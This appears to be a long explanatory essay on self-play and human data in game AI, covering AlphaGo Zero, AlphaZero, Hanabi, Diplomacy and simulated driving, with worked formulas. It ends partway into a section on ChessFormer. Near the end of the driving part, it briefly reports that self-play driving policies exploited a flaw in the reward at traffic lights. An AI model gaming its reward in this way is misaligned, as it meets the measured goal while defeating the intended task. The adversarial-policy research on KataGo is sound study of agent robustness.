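In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as each side's number of pieces. The program looked a few moves ahead, compared the resulting score with its score for the current position, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Correcting an early estimate with a later, better-informed one became known as temporal-difference learning. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro used it to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated the chance of winning from a backgammon position. As TD-Gammon played against itself, it moved each estimate toward the next one, and the last estimate toward the actual result. It reached master level, and experts adopted some of its unusual opening moves.

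Most of these programs still relied on what people knew about the game. According to Silver and colleagues, the strong self-play programs for chess, checkers, backgammon, Othello, Scrabble and poker all used features that people had designed by hand. In Go, self-play had produced only programs that played at a weak amateur level.

### AlphaGo

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Go has about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech history of the program. A player chooses from about 250 moves each turn, compared with 35 in chess. Programs also lacked a good evaluation function, because all Go stones have the same value and what matters is which groups will survive.

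In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need such a formula. A program using this method plays many quick random games to the end from the current position and records which moves win most often. Such programs could beat top professionals, but only with a four-stone head start.

AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network first used imitation learning to predict where a person would play, training on 30 million positions from strong players' games. DeepMind then improved it with reinforcement learning. The value network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. The search used the policy network to pick promising moves and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner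 of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, almost all of whom thought that no human would have played it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A perfect imitator of human players would almost never have played this move. AlphaGo could play it because its search can select a move that the policy network rates as unlikely if the positions that follow look good. Such odds don't prove that a move is superhuman, however, since AlphaGo gave the same odds to a move that Lee played against it, according to SMARTmania.

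AlphaGo learned from both human games and self-play, so we can't tell from its victory how much each contributed. AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games.

### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero combines one neural network with a tree search. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The network receives a position *s* and outputs a probability *p* for every move, along with a value *v* between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (that player will win). At first the network's weights are random and its outputs are useless.
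2. The tree search uses these outputs to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The result is a second and usually much better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks a move according to π. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the winner. The outcome *z* is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move, and −1 for the others.
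5. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and produces the next games, 25,000 at a time.

Each simulation in step 2 starts at the current position and follows a path through the possible moves. At every position on the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

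*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from the viewpoint of the player making it, and 0 if there were none;
- *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability *p* that the network gave the move;
- *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and Σ *N*(*s*, *b*) adds up these numbers for all legal moves *b*;
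- *C* is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

*Q* favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which few simulations have included. When the path reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates *Q* and *N* for every move along the path. Deep Blue's minimax search relied on the single best line of play, whereas this search averages over many.

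Take an invented position with three legal moves, after nine simulations, with *C* set to 1.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.6 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 3 / 7 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Side | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 × 3 / 4 = 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The network gave the corner the highest probability, but the side has led to better positions, so the tenth simulation tries the side. If the network rates the new position 0.2 for the player choosing the move, the side's average falls from 0.4 to (3 × 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.35.

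After all 1,600 simulations, early in a game, π is each move's share of the visits. (After the 30th move, the program simply plays the most visited move.) Training then reduces the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted outcome. The second is the negative sum of π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) over all moves, which is smallest when *p* equals π. The third is a small penalty that discourages the network from memorising particular games. It is the sum of the squares of the network's weights θ, written ‖θ‖², multiplied by *c* = 0.0001.

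Suppose the network gave the invented position a value of 0.1 and the player to move went on to win, so *z* is 1. The first term is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. With the visits below, the second term is 1.12, so the loss without the penalty is 1.93. The last column shows the result of one small training step, of size 0.1, on the raw scores the network uses to compute its outputs.

| Move | *p* before | Visits | π | *p* after |
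|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.60 | 320 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Side | 0.30 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Centre | 0.10 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The value rises from 0.1 to 0.27 and the loss drops to 1.62. In real training, each step averages over 2,048 positions, and a change to the weights affects the outputs for other positions too.

The second term of the loss is the formula for imitation learning, with the search in place of the human expert. So within a single round, the network learns to reproduce its data, as the ceiling argument describes. But the data come from a stronger player, which is the same network with a search added. Once the network has caught up with that player, adding the search again gives an even stronger player to copy.

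The rules of Go determine the score of every self-play game, so the final scores are correct however strange the games are. This also lets learning start from random play. The winner is easiest to predict near the end of a game, so the network's value estimates can improve there first. The search then uses them to choose better moves earlier in the game.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero went greedily for captures, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups live or die. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences from professional play, and later came to play some previously unknown variations instead. Ladders, long chains of threatened captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

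### How much the human games were worth

To find out what human data would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. When both networks were tested on professional games, the human-trained network correctly predicted the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, and the self-taught network in 49.0%. But the self-taught player was better at Go, and beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

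Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won the professional games, but in their table its error is 0.207, larger than the self-taught network's 0.177. If the table is right, the self-taught network was better at predicting the winners, even though it was worse at predicting the professionals' moves.

This is good evidence that predicting human moves and playing well are different skills. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling at the level of the best players, because amateurs played the KGS games. A larger version of the self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched the professionals' moves in 51.3% of positions, more often than the three-day version did, so the network did not simply become less human as it improved.

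The three-day version had played 4.9 million games against itself. It beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. The 40-day version, which had played 29 million games, played in a tournament against the earlier programs. The tournament used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

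| Program | Human games in training | Elo | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 | |

AlphaGo Zero had a better network than AlphaGo, so its 100–0 win does not prove that human games had held AlphaGo back. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of two human-designed improvements by training several network designs on identical games. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

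AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and basic search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. It became far stronger than the people who played them, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed features and quick simulated games to evaluate positions, so the result can't show whether starting from human games left it weaker.

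The last row of the table shows how much AlphaGo Zero depended on search. Without it, the network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, and search added 2,130 points. The trained network still needed search to play at a superhuman level.

### Chess, shogi and what people still supplied

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days at Go, and leading programs at the other two games. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, which then used a hand-written evaluation function. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, all earlier strong chess and shogi programs had combined alpha-beta search with game-specific knowledge.

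AlphaZero used the same method for every game, but it had to start from nothing each time because a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well. The training also took an enormous amount of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks.

In the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper, "without human knowledge" means without human knowledge of how to play well. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge the program did receive, and people also chose its network and search method.

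- The rules told it which moves were legal, what each move did to the board and who had won. The developers picked a scoring system that works on unfinished positions, because the usual Chinese, Japanese and Korean systems need settled borders between territories.
- The network received the board as a 19 × 19 image, and the training data included rotated and mirrored copies of each position, since these do not change the game.
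- The design of the network came from image recognition. Its input included the seven previous positions, because Go forbids some repetitions.
- The tree search and its selection rule were human inventions, although an automatic procedure tuned the settings.

This list contains no information about which legal moves are better than others. The developers even let the program fill the empty points that keep its own groups alive, a blunder that all previous programs were hard-coded to avoid.

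A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to predict what its moves would lead to, so its search did not use the rules. But the rules still decided who won its training games, and without those results the program would have had nothing to learn from.

### Can computation create information?

AlphaZero's success seems to conflict with the theorem that computation cannot create information. If the program receives only the rules of a game, where does its skill come from?

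The theorem is the data processing inequality. It uses Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy *H*, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find something out. The information that *Y* gives about *X* is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

If somebody computes *Z* from *Y*, without another look at *X*, then

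*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Suppose *X* is the suit of a playing card. The four suits are equally likely, so *X* has two bits of uncertainty. A blurred photograph, *Y*, shows only that the card is red. The card could still be a heart or a diamond, so one bit of uncertainty remains. The photograph therefore contains one bit of information about the suit, and no software that sharpens it can recover the other bit.

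For imitation, the inequality means that a network computed only from human games can't contain more information about good moves than the games do. The limit depends on the information in the games, not on the skill of the players. A million amateur games, with their results, may contain a lot of evidence about good play that no amateur has extracted.

For AlphaZero, *Y* is the rules and *X* is the best move in every position. The rules completely determine the best moves, since a machine with unlimited time could play out every possible game and work backward from the results. So *H*(*X* | *Y*) is zero, and the rules contain all the information about perfect play. The inequality therefore doesn't limit how much the network can learn about perfect play.

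This information is hard to extract. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, visiting every Go position once would take about 10¹⁶² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. On a smaller scale, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but most people have to do some work to find 83 and 97, and only then can they use them.

Shannon's theory doesn't account for this work, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use AlphaZero to argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is a defect. Another classical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program can produce AlphaZero's large network by running the training again, so by this measure AlphaZero has learned almost nothing.

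Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with a given computing budget can learn from data. Among all the models that run within that budget, they look for the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The epiplexity is the length of that model. What the model fails to predict counts as random for this observer, even if someone with a bigger computer could predict it.

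One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Someone with unlimited computing power would simulate every cell, but anyone else does better by learning about the shapes that emerge, some of which travel across the grid in predictable ways. The concepts of Go plausibly arise for the same reason, since a player who could search to the end of the game would not need to know that a certain shape usually survives.

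Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, and does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. AlphaZero's match results show that the structure it learned was useful for playing. The inequality still applies wherever the rules don't determine the answer. For example, MYCIN could not have worked out which bacterium a patient had, however much computation it used, if nobody had examined the patient.

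This limits how far AlphaGo Zero supports Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience. Its millions of games gave it no information about the outside world, because every result followed from rules it had from the start. Its success is strong evidence that a program can surpass people by working out the consequences of known rules, but it doesn't show whether a program could do the same where the rules are unknown, as in much of science.

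### Concepts that grandmasters did not know

A program could beat people by calculating more, without understanding anything they don't. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's network to find out what it had learned. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), they found that many human chess concepts had emerged during training, although the network had never seen a human game.

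Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers *h*, at each step of both lines. They then looked for a direction *w* in this space of activity, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

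*w* · *h*(preferred line) ≥ *w* · *h*(inferior line)

at every step. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, which they tested by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some positions that involved the concept and checking whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The concept also had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from human ones, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

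Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Afterward they studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

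Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the weakness, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination of the two was new.

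Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and there was no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. A puzzle counted as solved if the answer matched AlphaZero's move, so some of the gain may come from the grandmasters realising that they should look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. The low starting scores still matter for the ceiling argument. World champions with plenty of time missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves, and many of those moves made sense to them once they had seen the continuation.

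Go players have learned from programs too. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that the creative moves of superhuman programs had improved human play.

### Positions that superhuman programs misplay

Go programs needed a handicap against top players before AlphaGo, but they are now so strong that the players need one for a fair match. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. With a two-stone head start, he won two games to one. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game.

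Yet KataGo also loses to opponents that play Go badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could use KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves, but otherwise it played by the normal rules. It lost to human amateurs, but it learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

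It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the group. Human experts learned this strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

By Cunningham's standards, KataGo is better than the best single person but fails the super-strong test of being better than the best person on every question, because an ordinary amateur can see what it misses in these positions. An idealised form of self-play converges, in theory, on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real program that plays against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits the mistakes they both make.

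In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. KataGo's developer was already starting a small share of the self-play games from ring positions. The resulting network no longer lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computation won 81% of its games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move. At 4,096 simulations it won only 4%, so the defence made this attack much harder. But the attacker from the ninth round, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computation, still won 42% at 65,536 simulations.

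The third defence replaced the original type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness. The new program reached a professional standard of play but lost 78% of its games to an attacker using a variant of the same trick. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, and suggest training against a wider variety of opponents. None of the three defended programs became as hard to fool as a human player, and people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

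## Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving: self-play where people set the conventions

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Self-play can master such games without any information about people. It is less reliable when a program has partners or several rivals, because a good move then depends on what the others expect.

### Opponents and partners

Suppose Mia and Tom drive toward each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to their own left or their own right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and get 1 point each. Otherwise, they crash and lose 1 point each.

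| | Tom keeps left | Tom keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Mia keeps left | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Mia keeps right | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If Mia keeps left with probability *p* and Tom with probability *q*, each scores (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) points on average. Mia therefore does better by keeping left whenever Tom keeps left more than half the time.

Now suppose a program plays both drivers and starts out keeping left 51% of the time. Keeping left then scores slightly better than keeping right, so training makes it more common until the program always keeps left. If it had started at 49%, it would have ended up always keeping right. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing only their own choice. Both also earn the full point, so the program can't learn from its score which side people use. In a country that drives on the other side, the program crashes every time,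 and more self-play won't help.

In matching pennies, Mia and Tom each show heads or tails, and Mia wins a point from Tom if the coins match and loses one to him if they don't. Her expected score has the same formula as before, but his is now the negative of hers. If Mia picks at random, *p* is ½ and her expected score is zero whatever Tom does, so she doesn't need to know anything about him.

This holds for two-player zero-sum games in general. In a balanced game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent, and suitable self-play methods converge on one in theory. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason that self-play without human data succeeded in chess, Go and poker. Self-play has no such guarantee in games with partners, even with unlimited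 computing power.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see each other's cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards from 1 to 5 in order, and scores a point per card, up to 25. If someone plays a wrong card, the team loses one of its three lives. Players also share a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. A hint gives little information by itself, so good players rely on conventions about what it implies.

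Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with the best self-play method of the time, varying the network's design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but 2.52 when playing with each other. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

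A game with ten levers illustrates their remedy. Two strangers each pull a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, but two agents that trained separately will agree only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better if both picked the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

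Self-play trains strategies π₁ and π₂ to maximise the team's expected score, *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable under the rules. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so in every training game each agent sees its own random recolouring of the cards. A convention that red means "discard" then doesn't help, because the partner may see the red cards as blue.

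| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which of its own cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with other-play score almost as well with each other as agents trained with ordinary self-play do. Other-play doesn't remove every private convention, since agents can still learn to treat a hint about any colour as "play the fifth card".

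Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. With an other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a leading self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so an agent that plays well with similar agents may still play badly with people.

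The separately trained agents shared most of their code, which might have made cooperation easier. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this for other-play in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using eleven versions of the training code for another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents averaged 4.85 with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from the same one, which is no meaningful difference.

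But other-play can't solve Mia and Tom's problem. Swapping left and right leaves their game unchanged, so under random relabelling they crash half the time whatever strategy they use. Other-play helps when something in the game stands out, like the 0.9 lever, but which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary.

Surprisingly little of human Hanabi may be arbitrary in this sense. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players. They trained networks on more than 100,000 two-player games between people, then improved them with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Other agents then played 1,000 games with these stand-ins.

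| Training method | Human games used | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Learning the best response to an imitation model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Learning the best response to an imitation model | Over 100,000 | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning beat every method that used the small set of human games. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so at first the agent takes each hint literally. Further rounds of training build conventions on those literal meanings. People who have never met can presumably reason in a similar way, which would explain why the method fits human play well.

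In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 participants played Hanabi with various programs and gave agents based on off-belief learning some of the highest ratings for teamwork. So an agent can sometimes play well with people without human data, but it needs that data to learn conventions that nobody could work out from the rules.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order exactly matches the attack, and players rarely get far without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided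 by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried it on a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, France against Austria. DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. But an agent trained only to exploit DORA won at least 86% of the time, which shows that DORA was still far from a perfect equilibrium.

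In the seven-player game, the researchers played one agent against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that combines search with networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
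| Agent that began self-play from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began self-play from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among the SearchBots, so it was not simply the stronger player, yet SearchBot did terribly among the DORAs. Even two runs of the same training method were incompatible. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had found equilibria very different from the one people play. For example, when two players can both gain by attacking a third, they must agree on who attacks and who supports, and either arrangement works as long as everyone expects it.

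Starting from human games evidently helps, but self-play then tends to drift away from them. The 36.3% agent avoided some of the drift because its developers never updated the network that suggested moves during training. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues introduced a more direct method, which keeps a player's strategy π close to an imitation model of human play, τ, by maximising

expected score − λ × Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

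The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two strategies are identical and large if the program often makes moves that people avoid. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of move *a*, the best strategy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

On the narrow road, suppose that people keep left 99% of the time, λ is 1 and the program starts by choosing at random. Neither side of the road has an advantage yet, so the formula gives the human odds of 99 to 1 for left. In the next round, left is worth 0.98 points and right −0.98, and the odds rise to about 700 to 1. Self-play now reinforces the human convention. If the program had already settled on the right, a λ of 1 would still move it to the left, but a λ of 0.1 would not. A weak penalty can therefore tip a program that has not settled on a side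 toward the human equilibrium, but may not move it out of another one.

An earlier version of the method applied the penalty only during search. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it predicted human moves in 226 Diplomacy games as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored much higher. The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, also uses the penalty in self-play. It models the other players with a range of values for λ, some of which keep them close to human play, but picks its own moves with a very small λ. It therefore looks for strong replies to roughly human play.

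Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each, and came first and third in the Elo ranking of the 43 participants with at least five games. The top-ranked human averaged 25% over 13 games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. These results put Diplodocus at expert level. They don't prove that it was better than the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, because the standard errors were four to six percentage points. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

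### Driving with 30 minutes of demonstrations

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the same idea to simulated traffic. A vehicle gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward doesn't cover lanes, speed or giving way, so a program could earn it by driving aggressively or even in reverse. Earlier developers dealt with this by adding more rewards by hand, and one such system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine.

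Training has two stages.

1. A network learns by imitation from 200 recordings of human drivers, each nine seconds long, or 30 minutes in total. The researchers then freeze it and use it as the anchor, τ.
2. A new network starts from random behaviour and controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation. It learns from the reward, minus a penalty of 0.075 times the divergence between τ and its own policy. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplomacy, so it is largest when the policy neglects something a human driver might do.

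The second stage runs for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Cornelisse and colleagues used SMART for comparison, an imitation model that predicts traffic step by step, much as a language model predicts words. Its full training set has 500,000 recordings, or 52 days of driving, 2,500 times the 30 minutes. In the main test, the program drove one car through 10,000 new scenarios while everyone else followed their recorded paths.

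| Training method | Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions with recorded traffic | Collisions among copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |

On its own, the anchor network trained on 30 minutes of data completes only 37% of the scenarios without colliding or leaving the road. The policy anchored to it completes 97%, so the demonstrations did not limit its performance.

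The anchor also made the program drive more cautiously. Without it, the program reached its destination in 3.8 seconds on average and squeezed through narrow gaps, while with it the program took 6.4 seconds on average, kept more distance and gave way at intersections. In 10,000 scenarios, the unanchored program caused about 50 serious collisions (those that changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour), and an anchored program caused about one.

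But the anchor did not improve everything. The program with 30 minutes of demonstrations left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play, and both completed almost the same share of scenarios without any failure. In the 200 scenarios with the most crossing paths, the anchored program's at-fault collision rate rose to 2.6%, about the same as the 2.7% of SMART with 52 days of data. SMART crashed more often in the main test, but its driving was closer to human driving on a standard measure of realism.

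The human contribution also went beyond those thirty minutes. Self-play took its maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings of real traffic, even for the program without demonstrations. With only ten of these recordings, the anchored program's at-fault collision rate was 14%. No human took part in the tests, and a recorded car cannot brake for the program or react to a rude manoeuvre, so the results are only indirect evidence about driving among people.

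Other projects have used human data differently. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, anchored self-play to a large model of human driving instead of a small one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving data. In tests, they almost always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. They also ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Relying on cooperation works well in self-play because every other car runs a copy of the same policy.

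### What the rules leave open

Skill at Go means winning under fixed rules, but driving in traffic or playing Hanabi with a stranger also requires fitting in with what people do. Human data define the task for that part of the skill. The data processing inequality applies here because the payoffs on the narrow road contain no information about which side people use. A program could get this single bit from demonstrations, from a hand-written rule, or by trial and error among real drivers, which would cause some crashes.

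A program can become better than people at a task even if it needs them to define it. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a Hanabi agent on about 240,000 human games, using reinforcement learning and search that stayed close to human play. Then 56 people of mixed ability each played with the agent and with a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.18 points with the agent and 14.54 with the expert, but the standard errors were 1.3 and 1.5, so the difference could be due to chance.

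The agent's advantage came from games with less experienced players. Beginners scored 14.47 with it and 9.12 with an expert. Experts scored 19.29 with the agent and 23.14 with another expert. Serious players follow a few well-known sets of conventions, and most play on websites other than the one that supplied the agent's training games.

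## ChessFormer: a model that outplays the people it imitates

Unlike every program so far that learned from human games or driving and then surpassed people, ChessFormer had neither a reward nor a search. It is a small language model that learned chess by predicting the next character in written records of amateur games. Two versions played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used ChessFormer to test a theory of when imitators can beat the people they imitate.

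### A perfect imitator is only average

The theory starts with *k* experts. When expert *i* gets a question *x*, such as a chess position, they give answer *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns a reward, and an expert's score *R*(*f*ᵢ) is their average reward over a set of test questions. Zhang and colleagues say that a model transcends its experts if

*R*(model) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

which means that it scores higher than the best of them. This is Cunningham's strong standard, except that it counts only the people in the training data.

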